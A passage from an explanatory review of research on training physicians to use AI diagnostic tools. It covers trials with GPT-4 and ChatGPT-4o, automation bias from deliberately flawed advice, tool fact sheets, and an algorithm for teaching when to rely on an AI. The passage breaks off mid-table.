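The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of physicians who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. General practitioners gained 23.7 percentage points, and internists, who had started higher, gained 13.7.

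The rise of nearly 21 points could have come from the course, from GPT-4, or from having taken a similar test before. Every physician had all three, so their effects cannot be separated. A physician who skipped the course and pasted each question into GPT-4 might have done just as well. Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they considered a comparison group impractical because physicians would have little reason to sit two long tests without the course as a reward. They could still have given everyone the course and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 in the first test. Comparing the two halves' scores on that test would have shown what GPT-4 added without the course.

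Qunaibi and colleagues nevertheless think that GPT-4 alone is unlikely to explain the gain. They cite *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, without taking a course first. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The comparison is weak support because the tasks were very different. Goh and colleagues asked for open-ended reasoning, whereas Qunaibi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a physician can enter into a chatbot in full. Qunaibi and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because of its strong published results on examination-style questions. Their physicians also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

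The physicians spent longer on each correct answer after the course. Qunaibi and colleagues suggest this may reflect more careful checking, but it may equally reflect time spent typing questions and reading replies. Recording each physician's answer before and after they saw GPT-4's could have distinguished these explanations. The study also included no deliberately wrong advice, so it did not measure how often physicians over-relied on GPT-4. A physician who accepted everything GPT-4 proposed and one who checked every answer could have received the same score.

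Physicians' attitudes also shifted, with the share who believed that AI is right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning nearly tripling. Whether their trust became better calibrated depends on how often GPT-4 was right on such questions. Another limitation is that only about one in five of the 1,665 eligible physicians completed the study, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most.

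### What the physicians in Pakistan had learned

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran two randomised trials with physicians who had received far more teaching. Their access trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether trained physicians reason better with an LLM than without one. Their planted-error trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when some of the LLM's advice is wrong.

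All the physicians in both trials had completed 20 hours of training, twice the minimum the researchers had set in advance. The access trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists the training topics as the use of ChatGPT-4o, prompt engineering and ways of evaluating output. For the planted-error trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists nearly the same topics and adds that the course had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. LUMS says the access trial's training included how to recognise when the AI gets things wrong.

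The course taught general AI literacy, but only about LLMs. Lessons on what LLMs can do and how to question their answers apply to any LLM, but they would help little with a tool that marks X-rays. The practice with ChatGPT made the course partly about one product, but none of the listed headings covers what full tool-specific instruction would include, such as ChatGPT-4o's measured accuracy on different kinds of patients. A physician could finish such a course knowing that the model sometimes invents findings, but not whether it does so more often for, say, children or people with several diseases.

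The lessons on prompting also had little bearing on the planted-error trial, because the researchers offered physicians ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Only the lessons on evaluating output could protect them from the errors.

### Trained physicians with and without an LLM

In the access trial, 58 licensed physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. They were randomly assigned to use either conventional resources alone or GPT-4o as well. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for each part and converted the total to a percentage.

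Physicians with the LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent roughly ten minutes on each case.

The scoring may have favoured the LLM group somewhat. Choosing the best diagnosis earned at most two points, and much of the credit came from listing findings and next steps. LLMs readily produce such lists, so a physician who copied a thorough one would have gained points even if the final diagnosis stayed the same. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

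The LLM alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so physicians must have ignored some of its good answers or failed to prompt it for them. But according to LUMS, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A physician who could recognise such cases and follow the LLM in the rest would outscore both the LLM alone and the average assisted physician.

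*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* concludes that its results underscore the need for AI education. The trial cannot support that conclusion by itself, because both groups of physicians, with and without the LLM, had taken the same course, so it measured what access to an LLM adds for trained physicians.

A comparison with the trial by Goh and colleagues is more suggestive. In that trial, Sánchez reports, GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians working without it scored 18 points lower, and access to it narrowed the gap by only two points. In the Pakistan trial, access narrowed a gap of about 40 points by nearly 29. Training is one possible reason for the difference. Goh and colleagues had suggested that their physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted a first impression, and a 20-hour course might correct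 both faults. Sánchez notes, however, that nobody tested these explanations.

The contrast could have other explanations, since the trials used different models and took place in different health systems. Physicians who score 43% unaided also have more reason to defer to an LLM than those who score 74%. Deferring would have helped the Pakistani physicians in the access trial, where the LLM was usually right. It would hurt them whenever the LLM was wrong, but the access trial included no planted errors to test this.

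### Trained physicians given wrong advice

In the planted-error trial, run in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases appeared in random order so that physicians could not predict which advice was wrong.

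Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on the same kind of rubric, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases when offered the unaltered advice and 76.1% when offered the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

The 14-point figure is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors, so it understates the effect on those three. If the other three were unaffected, the loss averaged about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of about 40 points on the flawed cases.

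Part of this gap probably comes from good advice helping physicians rather than bad advice harming them, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The trial had no third group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians who were offered flawed advice did worse than they would have done on their own.

The physicians did not always follow ChatGPT's wrong advice. If every planted error had changed the leading diagnosis and every physician had accepted it, the group would have chosen correctly in only about 45% of cases, rather than the actual 76%. Some physicians never looked at the wrong advice, and others must have recognized that it was wrong or combined it with what they already knew.

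The average loss also depends on the trial's high error rate. If physicians lost the same 28 points on each flawed case but only one case in ten were flawed, their average score would fall by 2.8 points, though a small average loss can include a few very serious mistakes.

### Does the planted-error trial show that training fails?

The trial compared good AI advice with bad among physicians who had all taken the training, and it did not measure anything about the brain. Many readers have nevertheless taken it as proof that education does not work. AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, wrote, "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." The newsletter attributes the 14-point loss to AI exposure and calls the lower-scoring group "AI-assisted", although both groups had AI advice.

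The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which is good reason to doubt that a course alone can make AI advice safe. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested prompts at the moment of decision. The trial doesn't show how much protection the course gave, because nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done with the same cases. Its result is compatible with training having halved the damage, if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, having made no difference, if they would have lost 14, or having made matters worse, if they would have lost only 8.

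A table of the available scores by training and AI access shows the gap in the evidence. The scores in each row come from a different test and different physicians, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | No course, no AI | No course, with AI | Course, no AI | Course, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | – | – |
| Qunaibi and colleagues | 56.9% | – | – | 77.6% |
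| Access trial | – | – | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| Planted-error trial | – | – | – | 84.9% (unaltered advice), 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |

No study has a score in both of the most important columns, "No course, with AI" and "Course, with AI". Measuring how well training protects against wrong advice would also require splitting each of those two groups between good and flawed recommendations. The effect of training would then be the drop in score from flawed recommendations among untrained physicians minus the drop among trained ones.

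A trial comparing trained and untrained physicians would have to be large. The margin of error on the 14-point loss is about 5.7 points either way. Adding 44 untrained physicians would give a margin of about 8 points (5.7 × √2) on the difference between the two groups' losses. If training had reduced the loss from 20 points to 14, a trial of 88 physicians would usually fail to detect the difference. Detecting it four times out of five would take more than 300 physicians. A small trial that finds no benefit from a course is therefore weak evidence that the course doesn't help.

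Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* describes a trial planned by Peking University Third Hospital, which would enrol 240 rural physicians and examine both access to an LLM and training in its use. The course is brief but unusually practical, covering how to verify an LLM's output, medication safety, signs that a patient needs referral, and high-risk situations in which physicians should not rely on an LLM at all. In some of the planned test cases, physicians would use DeepSeek-V4 from the start. In others, they would answer first and then use the model for a second opinion, which would provide the initial answers needed to calculate reliance. The published outline does not mention planted errors, so the trial may show whether training improves decisions overall without showing whether it helps physicians reject bad advice.

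### Is the problem specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the planted-error trial by arguing that its effect resembles that of any misinformation. A physician given a wrong laboratory result or a mistaken letter from a specialist is also likely to diagnose less well, and few people would attribute that to a particular tendency to trust machines. The trial cannot rule out this explanation, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment described earlier, in which wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labeled as AI or human, supports their view.

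If they are right, the result is weaker evidence of automation bias than the trial's title implies, but the practical danger remains. A physician may ask a specialist about one patient in twenty but an LLM about every patient, so misinformation from the LLM, which is always available and usually right, has more chances to do harm.

The reply implies that lessons on how LLMs work would be less useful than practice in testing advice from any source. Physicians could, for example, write down a diagnosis before asking for help, then look for findings that the suggested diagnosis doesn't explain. The cases in which the Pakistani physicians outperformed the AI, which involved warning signs and contextual details, would be good material for this practice.

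Teaching physicians simply to distrust AI instead would lead them to reject many correct diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, each gave the correct main diagnosis in 36 of 40 test cases.

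## Telling clinicians where a particular tool performs well or poorly

A physician who has learned that AI systems can fail on unfamiliar kinds of patients still has to decide whether to trust a particular tool's advice about a particular patient. Tool-specific instruction aims to help by telling clinicians in which cases to give the tool's advice more or less weight than usual, and what to do differently in them.

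### What the instruction contains

The table lists the main items, with example entries for a hypothetical tool for detecting collapsed lungs. Portable films are X-rays taken at the bedside.

| Item | Entry for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests whether an adult's chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung; does not look for anything else |
| Population tested | 4,000 adults at three city hospitals; no children |
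| Alert threshold | Marks the film when the score reaches 30 out of 100 |
| Accuracy by image type | 95% on standard films, 70% on portable films |
| Accuracy by patient group | Similar in men and women; unknown in patients with earlier lung surgery |
| Known failure cases | Mistakes skin folds for the edge of a collapsed lung |
| What to do on disagreement | Standard film: look again before overruling the tool. Portable film: use your own reading, and ask a colleague if unsure |

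The other figures hold only for the intended use and population. Even within those limits, one tool's performance can vary widely. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes Caption Guidance, software that coaches a user through an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the software's main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 adults. Experts judged the images good enough to assess the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of cases, but good enough to assess the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein, in only 57.5%. A user told only the first figure would trust the vein images too much.

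Many tools calculate a score for each case and raise an alert only when the score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more disease but also produces more false alarms. Clinicians need to know where the threshold is because it affects what the absence of an alert means. An unmarked film is fairly reassuring if the tool marks anything slightly suspicious, but much less so if it marks only the clearest cases.

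Clinicians also need to know what information the tool lacks. According to *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings on chest X-rays, most AI tools for reading these X-rays analyse only the frontal image, while the radiologist can also look at the side view. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to overrule the tool when the side view settles a doubtful case.

Elnaeem recommends a fixed sequence of steps for sonographers, the staff who perform ultrasound scans, when they disagree with an AI tool. They first check the image and its labels, then repeat the measurement by hand. If the disagreement remains, they record their own finding as the main result, note the AI's output beside it and consult the interpreting physician. Elnaeem presents this as a personal recommendation without direct evidence. The sequence suits a tool that is weaker than its user, but if the tool is stronger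 on some cases, always putting the human finding first would waste good advice.

In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed a "Model Facts" label to inform clinicians about a model. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, a review, recommends similar fact sheets covering intended uses, warnings about inappropriate uses, performance in different subgroups, sources of training data, known limitations and criteria for withdrawing the tool. That list omits what to do when the clinician and the tool disagree, which pathologists in one study found most useful.

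### What pathologists wanted to know first

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's general strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its point of view, which includes whose diagnoses it learned from and whether it tends to grade cancers more or less severely. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

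Some of the same researchers then wrote an introduction to the model, which they describe in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021). They found that accuracy figures alone did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the model, because they did not know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case.

The engineers had already begun comparing the model with general pathologists. The model was particularly helpful in separating grade group 1, the least severe cancers, from grade group 2, and could keep pathologists from grading the milder cancers too high. The team therefore made it a rule that a pathologist who is unsure between the two groups should consider the model's answer carefully when it chooses group 1.

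The introduction also prepared pathologists for strange errors. The model might, for example, mark one half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake no pathologist would make. The team explained that the model matched learned visual patterns without using any knowledge of biology. Without this explanation, pathologists might have stopped trusting a model that was reliable in most other respects.

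Twenty pathologists studied the introduction as a slide deck, then graded biopsies with and without the model. They also received a short summary in each of the eight weeks when they reviewed biopsy slides. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the rule about grade groups 1 and 2.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Did not recall it | 69% | 72% |

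The similar scores without AI make it less likely that those who recalled the rule were simply better pathologists, but they may have been more attentive or more willing to accept the model's help. Cai and colleagues made this comparison only after the study ended, and caution that it can't establish cause. Every pathologist received the introduction, so the study can't show how they would have performed without it. It does show that such lessons fade easily, since almost half of the pathologists did not mention the main rule despite the weekly summaries.

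Asking people what they want to know is a limited way to design instruction. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health professionals, patients, students and other staff. Participants' top priority was human review of automated decisions, which 84% considered critical. Knowing that this review takes place does not help the reviewer recognise a wrong answer, though the review itself may be a sensible safeguard. The workshops recorded what participants required before they would accept a tool, but did not test their decisions.

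### When knowing the weak cases helps

The invented tool in the first table shows how much a clinician could gain. It is right on 95% of standard films, which make up 80% of the cases, and on 70% of portable films, which make up the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 80% of both kinds of film. By always following the tool, the clinician would be right 90% of the time. By following it only on standard films and using their own reading on portable ones, they would do better:

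0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but all of that gain comes from the portable films, where accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Patients who get portable films are often the sickest, so an average over all films understates the benefit.

The general formula for the gain is

gain = share of weak cases × (clinician's accuracy on them − tool's accuracy on them)

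If the clinician is also right on only 70% of portable films, replacing the tool's answers with their own gains nothing, even though they know exactly where the tool is weak. If they are right on only 60%, overriding the tool lowers overall accuracy by two points. In these cases, knowing the tool's weakness can help only if the clinician does something else, such as asking a more experienced colleague or ordering a CT scan.

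Telling clinicians which films a tool reads poorly may not help if they find the same films just as difficult. Cai and colleagues warn that a model may do well where its users do well and poorly where they struggle. An instructor therefore needs to know how accurate the clinicians are on the tool's weak cases, as well as how accurate the tool is. A specialist and a trainee may need opposite advice about the same films.

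The gain also depends on clinicians distrusting the tool only where it performs poorly. In the example, the clinician is 15 points less accurate than the tool on standard films. If learning about the tool's weakness on portable films leads them to use their own reading instead of the tool's on one standard film in six, they lose 0.8 × 1/6 × 15, or two points, which cancels the whole gain.

### Physicians who learned about a model's weakness after seeing its advice

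In the example, the clinician acts on what they know. To test whether physicians do this, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave them information in stages. The 32 physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which favoured red, and then a simulated AI model's predictions for the individual patient. After that, they learned how the model had performed in external tests and whether its training data had included similar patients. They chose a treatment at every stage, so the researchers could see which information changed their choices.

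The predictions alone changed many decisions. For one patient, the model predicted that the red treatment would bring no survival benefit and worse side effects, and 28 of the 32 physicians switched to the blue treatment. The model's training data did include patients similar to this one.

The results were more worrying for a patient whom the trial would have excluded and whose type was missing from the model's training data. The model again predicted no benefit from red, and 23 physicians switched to blue. When they learned about the gap in the training data, they became less confident, but only three changed their choice.

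For another patient with the same gap, the disclosure had more effect, and nine physicians changed their choice. The model had predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects from blue. Because these predictions favored different options, doubts about the model may have been enough to change the decision.

These results do not prove that the physicians relied too much on the model. The patients were invented, so neither treatment was the correct answer. The trial did not cover these patients either, so physicians who rejected the model's prediction had little other evidence to use. The study could measure whether the disclosure changed decisions, but not whether it improved them.

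The physicians also saw encouraging results from the external tests alongside the warning about the training data. Six of them discussed the first of these two patients in interviews. One regarded the missing training data as a minor disclaimer because the model had performed well. Another became more confident in the model because its makers had been open about the gap. Instructions for a real tool could reduce this ambiguity by also stating what clinicians should do. "Do not use this prediction for patients with kidney disease" is harder to misread than a statement that the training data included few such patients.

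For three of the 12 patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a comparable group of real-world patients. Their confidence rose when the model had reproduced the results and fell when it had not. But 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure what this check involved or described it incorrectly. They could respond to a pass or a fail, but most would have struggled to judge whether the check was relevant to their patient.

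The disclosure may have had less effect because the physicians received it after choosing a treatment. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software could require clinicians to review a model's quality before showing them its prediction, but their experiment did not compare this order with the one it used. All the participants were under 40 and most were still in training, so more experienced specialists might respond differently.

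### Radiologists who knew how accurate the AI was

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave much fuller instruction, and gave it in advance. Their 227 radiologists learned how the developers had built an AI model for chest X-rays, how accurate it was on various diseases, and how it compared with radiologists. They also learned that the model used only the X-ray. They looked at 50 examples with the model's output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start.

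The radiologists then estimated the probability of disease from X-rays, with or without the AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest diseases have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions helped when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, but did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the correct answers on average.

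Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how the mistakes combine:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of AI evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

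The odds are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that they do not. The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. A reader who gives the AI too little weight has *b* less than *d*.

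Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. Across all patients, the AI's output is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it. If that output were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. But the AI is responding to the same patch, and among patients whose films show one, its output might be only 1.2 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The correct odds are then 3.6 to 1, or 78%.

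Suppose the radiologist overlooks this overlap but also gives the AI only half weight, so *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 1. The factor of four shrinks to its square root, two, and the final odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. The radiologist is still too sure of pneumonia, despite giving the AI too little weight.

A table of accuracy figures would not correct the second mistake, because it does not show how much of the tool's evidence the clinician already has. Radiologists would need to learn that agreement with the AI is weak confirmation when both judgments rely on the same visible feature. The clinical history is separate evidence, because the AI never had access to it.

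Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. The rule for portable films similarly has clinicians use the tool's answer on one kind of film and their own on the other, without combining them. This loses some information, but it may be easier than calculating the odds correctly. Agarwal and colleagues also found that many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training that achieved this would be valuable.

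The experiment shows that knowing a tool's accuracy and passing a test on the instructions are not enough to make good use of its advice. Since every radiologist received the instruction, the experiment can't establish whether it helped. A general warning about automation bias might have made matters worse, because these radiologists already gave too little weight to a fairly accurate AI.

### Do physicians ignore warnings that a tool is unreliable?

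According to Elnaeem's review, clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the AI system was unreliable. If true, this would be strong evidence against relying on instruction. However, the only study in the review's reference list that fits this description, *Do as AI say* (2021) by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, does not support the claim.

Gaube and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight cases from chest X-rays. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system called CHEST-AI in one condition and to an experienced radiologist in the other. They described both the AI's and the radiologist's record as "on par with experts in the field" and gave the physicians no warning about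 either.

Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this had no clear effect on how often they followed it.

The description of the AI may have contributed to the errors. The researchers told the physicians that the advice came from a source as good as an expert, so it was partly reasonable for them to follow it, even though a quarter of it was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how physicians respond to wrong advice from a recommended source, but it does not show whether a warning would have protected them.

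The study by Hussain and colleagues comes closer to testing a warning, because its physicians learned that a model lacked training data on patients like theirs. But this information described only a likely weakness and came with good results from external tests. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to receive no warning, a general warning that the tool is unreliable, or a specific warning such as "this tool often misses small collapses on portable films". Like any test of reliance, it would need to include both correct and incorrect advice.

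### When nobody has the figures

For many tools, an instructor would have trouble filling in the table at the start of this section. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, but authorisation does not guarantee detailed results. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that most authorisations rested on retrospective studies at a single site, with limited information about patients, performance or likely failures. Elnaeem notes that validation studies often do not report results for different patient groups.

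Sometimes the developers do not have the figures either. The pathologists whom Cai and colleagues consulted wanted to know how the prostate model handled particular tissue patterns and damaged samples. The team could not tell them at first, because its experts had labelled each image only with a cancer grade. Nobody can calculate accuracy on crushed tissue, for example, unless someone has recorded which samples are crushed. The team eventually paid for this extra labelling, mainly because the model had stopped getting better and the team hoped to improve it. Algorithms can help find cases that a model handles poorly and that nobody thought to label, but developers cannot publish results by group, even if the law requires it, until someone has collected them.

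A hospital could measure a tool's performance on its own patients, but Abdelqader and colleagues report that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. Performance is also harder to measure on small groups of cases. Suppose a hospital tests the invented tool on 50 portable films and finds that it is right on 35. That is 70% accuracy, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the hospital can't rule out that the tool is as good as a clinician who is right 80% of the time. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 films. If one portable film in 20 shows a collapsed lung, those 320 films would include only about 16 collapses, too few to estimate precisely how many the tool misses.

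Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each film. Agarwal and colleagues had five specialists read all 324 of their cases, which few hospitals could afford to do for every tool. It is cheaper to use the hospital's existing reports, but radiologists may have written some of them after seeing the tool's output. Any of the tool's errors that a radiologist accepted would then count as correct answers, and the hospital would underestimate the tool's weaknesses.

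If there are no accuracy figures for a group of patients, instructors should tell clinicians that the tool's accuracy on that group is unknown. Clinicians should not take this as proof that the tool performs poorly on the group, or assume that its overall accuracy applies. In the invented example, a clinician who is right on 80% of portable films should follow the tool on those films only if it is likely to be right more often. A hospital with time to check only one group could choose patients who are common on its wards but rare in the developer's tests.

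## Finding a tool's weak cases by algorithm and teaching them

When nobody has labelled the kinds of case on which a tool might fail, an algorithm can search for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build an onboarding course in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm finds groups of similar cases on which people rely on an AI's advice too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and the course teaches people what to do with such cases. Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, not on clinicians.

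### How the algorithm finds where reliance goes wrong

For each case, the algorithm needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and a record of whether people who see the AI's answer use it. This record matters because a weakness of the tool does little harm if everyone already ignores the tool on those cases. The algorithm therefore looks for cases where people habitually rely on the tool badly, and these are not always the cases where the tool makes most of its errors.

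A neural network turns each case into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that works like a position on a map. Similar cases lie close together, so two photographs of a motorway at night are near each other even if nobody has labelled them. The position also includes the AI's advice, so a region can be limited to, say, cases in which the AI reports no disease.

Each region is a ball around a central point. The algorithm adjusts the centre, the radius and the weight of each dimension until it finds the region where a simple rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors. In words,

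gain = errors people make by habit in the region − errors they would make by following the rule

In symbols,

*G*(*N*) = Σ [*L*(*y*, *h*₀) − *L*(*y*, *h*₁)], summed over the cases in region *N*

Here *y* is the correct answer to a case, *h*₀ is the answer a person reaches by habit, and *h*₁ is the answer they would reach by following the rule. The loss *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

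A region must also be worth teaching. If there are *n* cases in total, the algorithm requires that

- the region holds between *β*ₗ*n* and *β*ᵤ*n* cases;
- the same choice, using or ignoring the AI, is best for at least a share *α* of them;
- the gain is at least *δ*.

In one test, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and set the consistency *α* at 80% and the minimum gain at 2. The size limits exclude very small regions, which may reflect a few chance results, and very large ones, which are too vague to remember. The consistency requirement limits the number of exceptions to each rule.

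Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays and a tool that marks collapsed lungs. On 60 bedside films, a fold of skin looks like the edge of a lung. Radiologists working alone are right on 51 of these films and the tool on 36. By habit, the radiologists accept the tool's answer on 40 of the films and use their own on the other 20. If the errors are spread evenly, their habit produces

40 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.15 = 16 + 3 = 19 errors

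Ignoring the tool on all 60 films would produce nine errors, so the gain is ten. The region holds 6% of the cases, which is within the limits, and it is consistent enough. The algorithm counts a case in favour of the AI only if the AI is right and the person is wrong. That is true of at most nine films here, so at least 51 of the 60 (85%) count in favour of ignoring the tool.

This method counts ties as a reason to ignore the AI. With *α* at 80%, a "use the AI" rule would need a region where people are wrong and the AI is right in four cases out of five. Radiologists misread few groups of X-rays that often. To correct under-reliance, a hospital would have to relax the constraint.

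After finding a region, the algorithm recalculates the possible gains on the assumption that people will follow the new rule there, then searches again. It stops when it has found enough regions or when no remaining region offers the minimum gain.

### Putting a region into words

People can't easily tell whether a new case belongs to a region that is described only as a ball in a space of numbers. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) left learners to describe each region themselves. Crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty of them worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, and wrote a rule about when to trust the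 AI.

Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote accurate rules, meaning rules that named the topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. On 15 test questions, people with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Learning the right rule may have helped, but these participants may also have been more careful readers. Even those with accurate rules often let the AI answer questions it got wrong.

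The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, only slightly more than an untaught group, which scored 57.6. However, only the untaught group could see the AI's answers during the test. The taught group had to decide whether to hand each question to the AI without seeing its answer, so the comparison may understate the effect of the teaching.

Because half the learners had not understood the intended lesson, the 2023 method has a language model write the descriptions. The model receives short captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, and summarises what sets the inside cases apart. The algorithm then looks for two counterexamples: a case outside the region that fits the summary well, and a case inside that fits it badly. The model uses both to write a new summary, and the process repeats for several rounds. The outside cases help make the summary specific. For photographs that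 all contained apples, the model wrote "fruit" without the outside cases and "apple" with them.

In the invented hospital, the language model might start with "bedside X-rays of elderly patients". The algorithm would then find an X-ray that fits this description but lies outside the region and shows no skin fold. After a few rounds, the rule might read, "On a bedside X-ray with a skin fold across the lung, ignore the tool and use your own reading."

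### What the learner does

Learners first practise the task alone, then read a card about the AI, much like the fact sheets proposed for clinical tools. The card lists the AI's training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on some broad groups of cases.

Each lesson then covers one region. Learners answer a case from the region, with the option of using the AI's answer, and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons whose cases they got wrong. Some clinicians are taught much less about a tool. In the aneurysm experiment described earlier, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the readers' introduction to the AI consisted of five correct findings, chosen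 partly to build trust.

### Traffic lights and examination questions

Mozannar and colleagues first recorded how 25 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with and without an AI. From these records, the algorithm found ten regions. The researchers then tested four groups of 50 new participants on sets of 20 photographs. The first group worked both alone and with the AI. The second took the full course, then worked both with and without on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI. The third took a shorter course, which had practice cases and feedback but no descriptions and was based on regions that a different algorithm found. The fourth saw the recommendations but had no lessons.

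The researchers repeated the experiment, without the shortened course, on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including anatomy, marketing and statistics. The AI was GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Every group in both experiments read the card, so the results show what the lessons added beyond this fact sheet.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
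|---|---|---|
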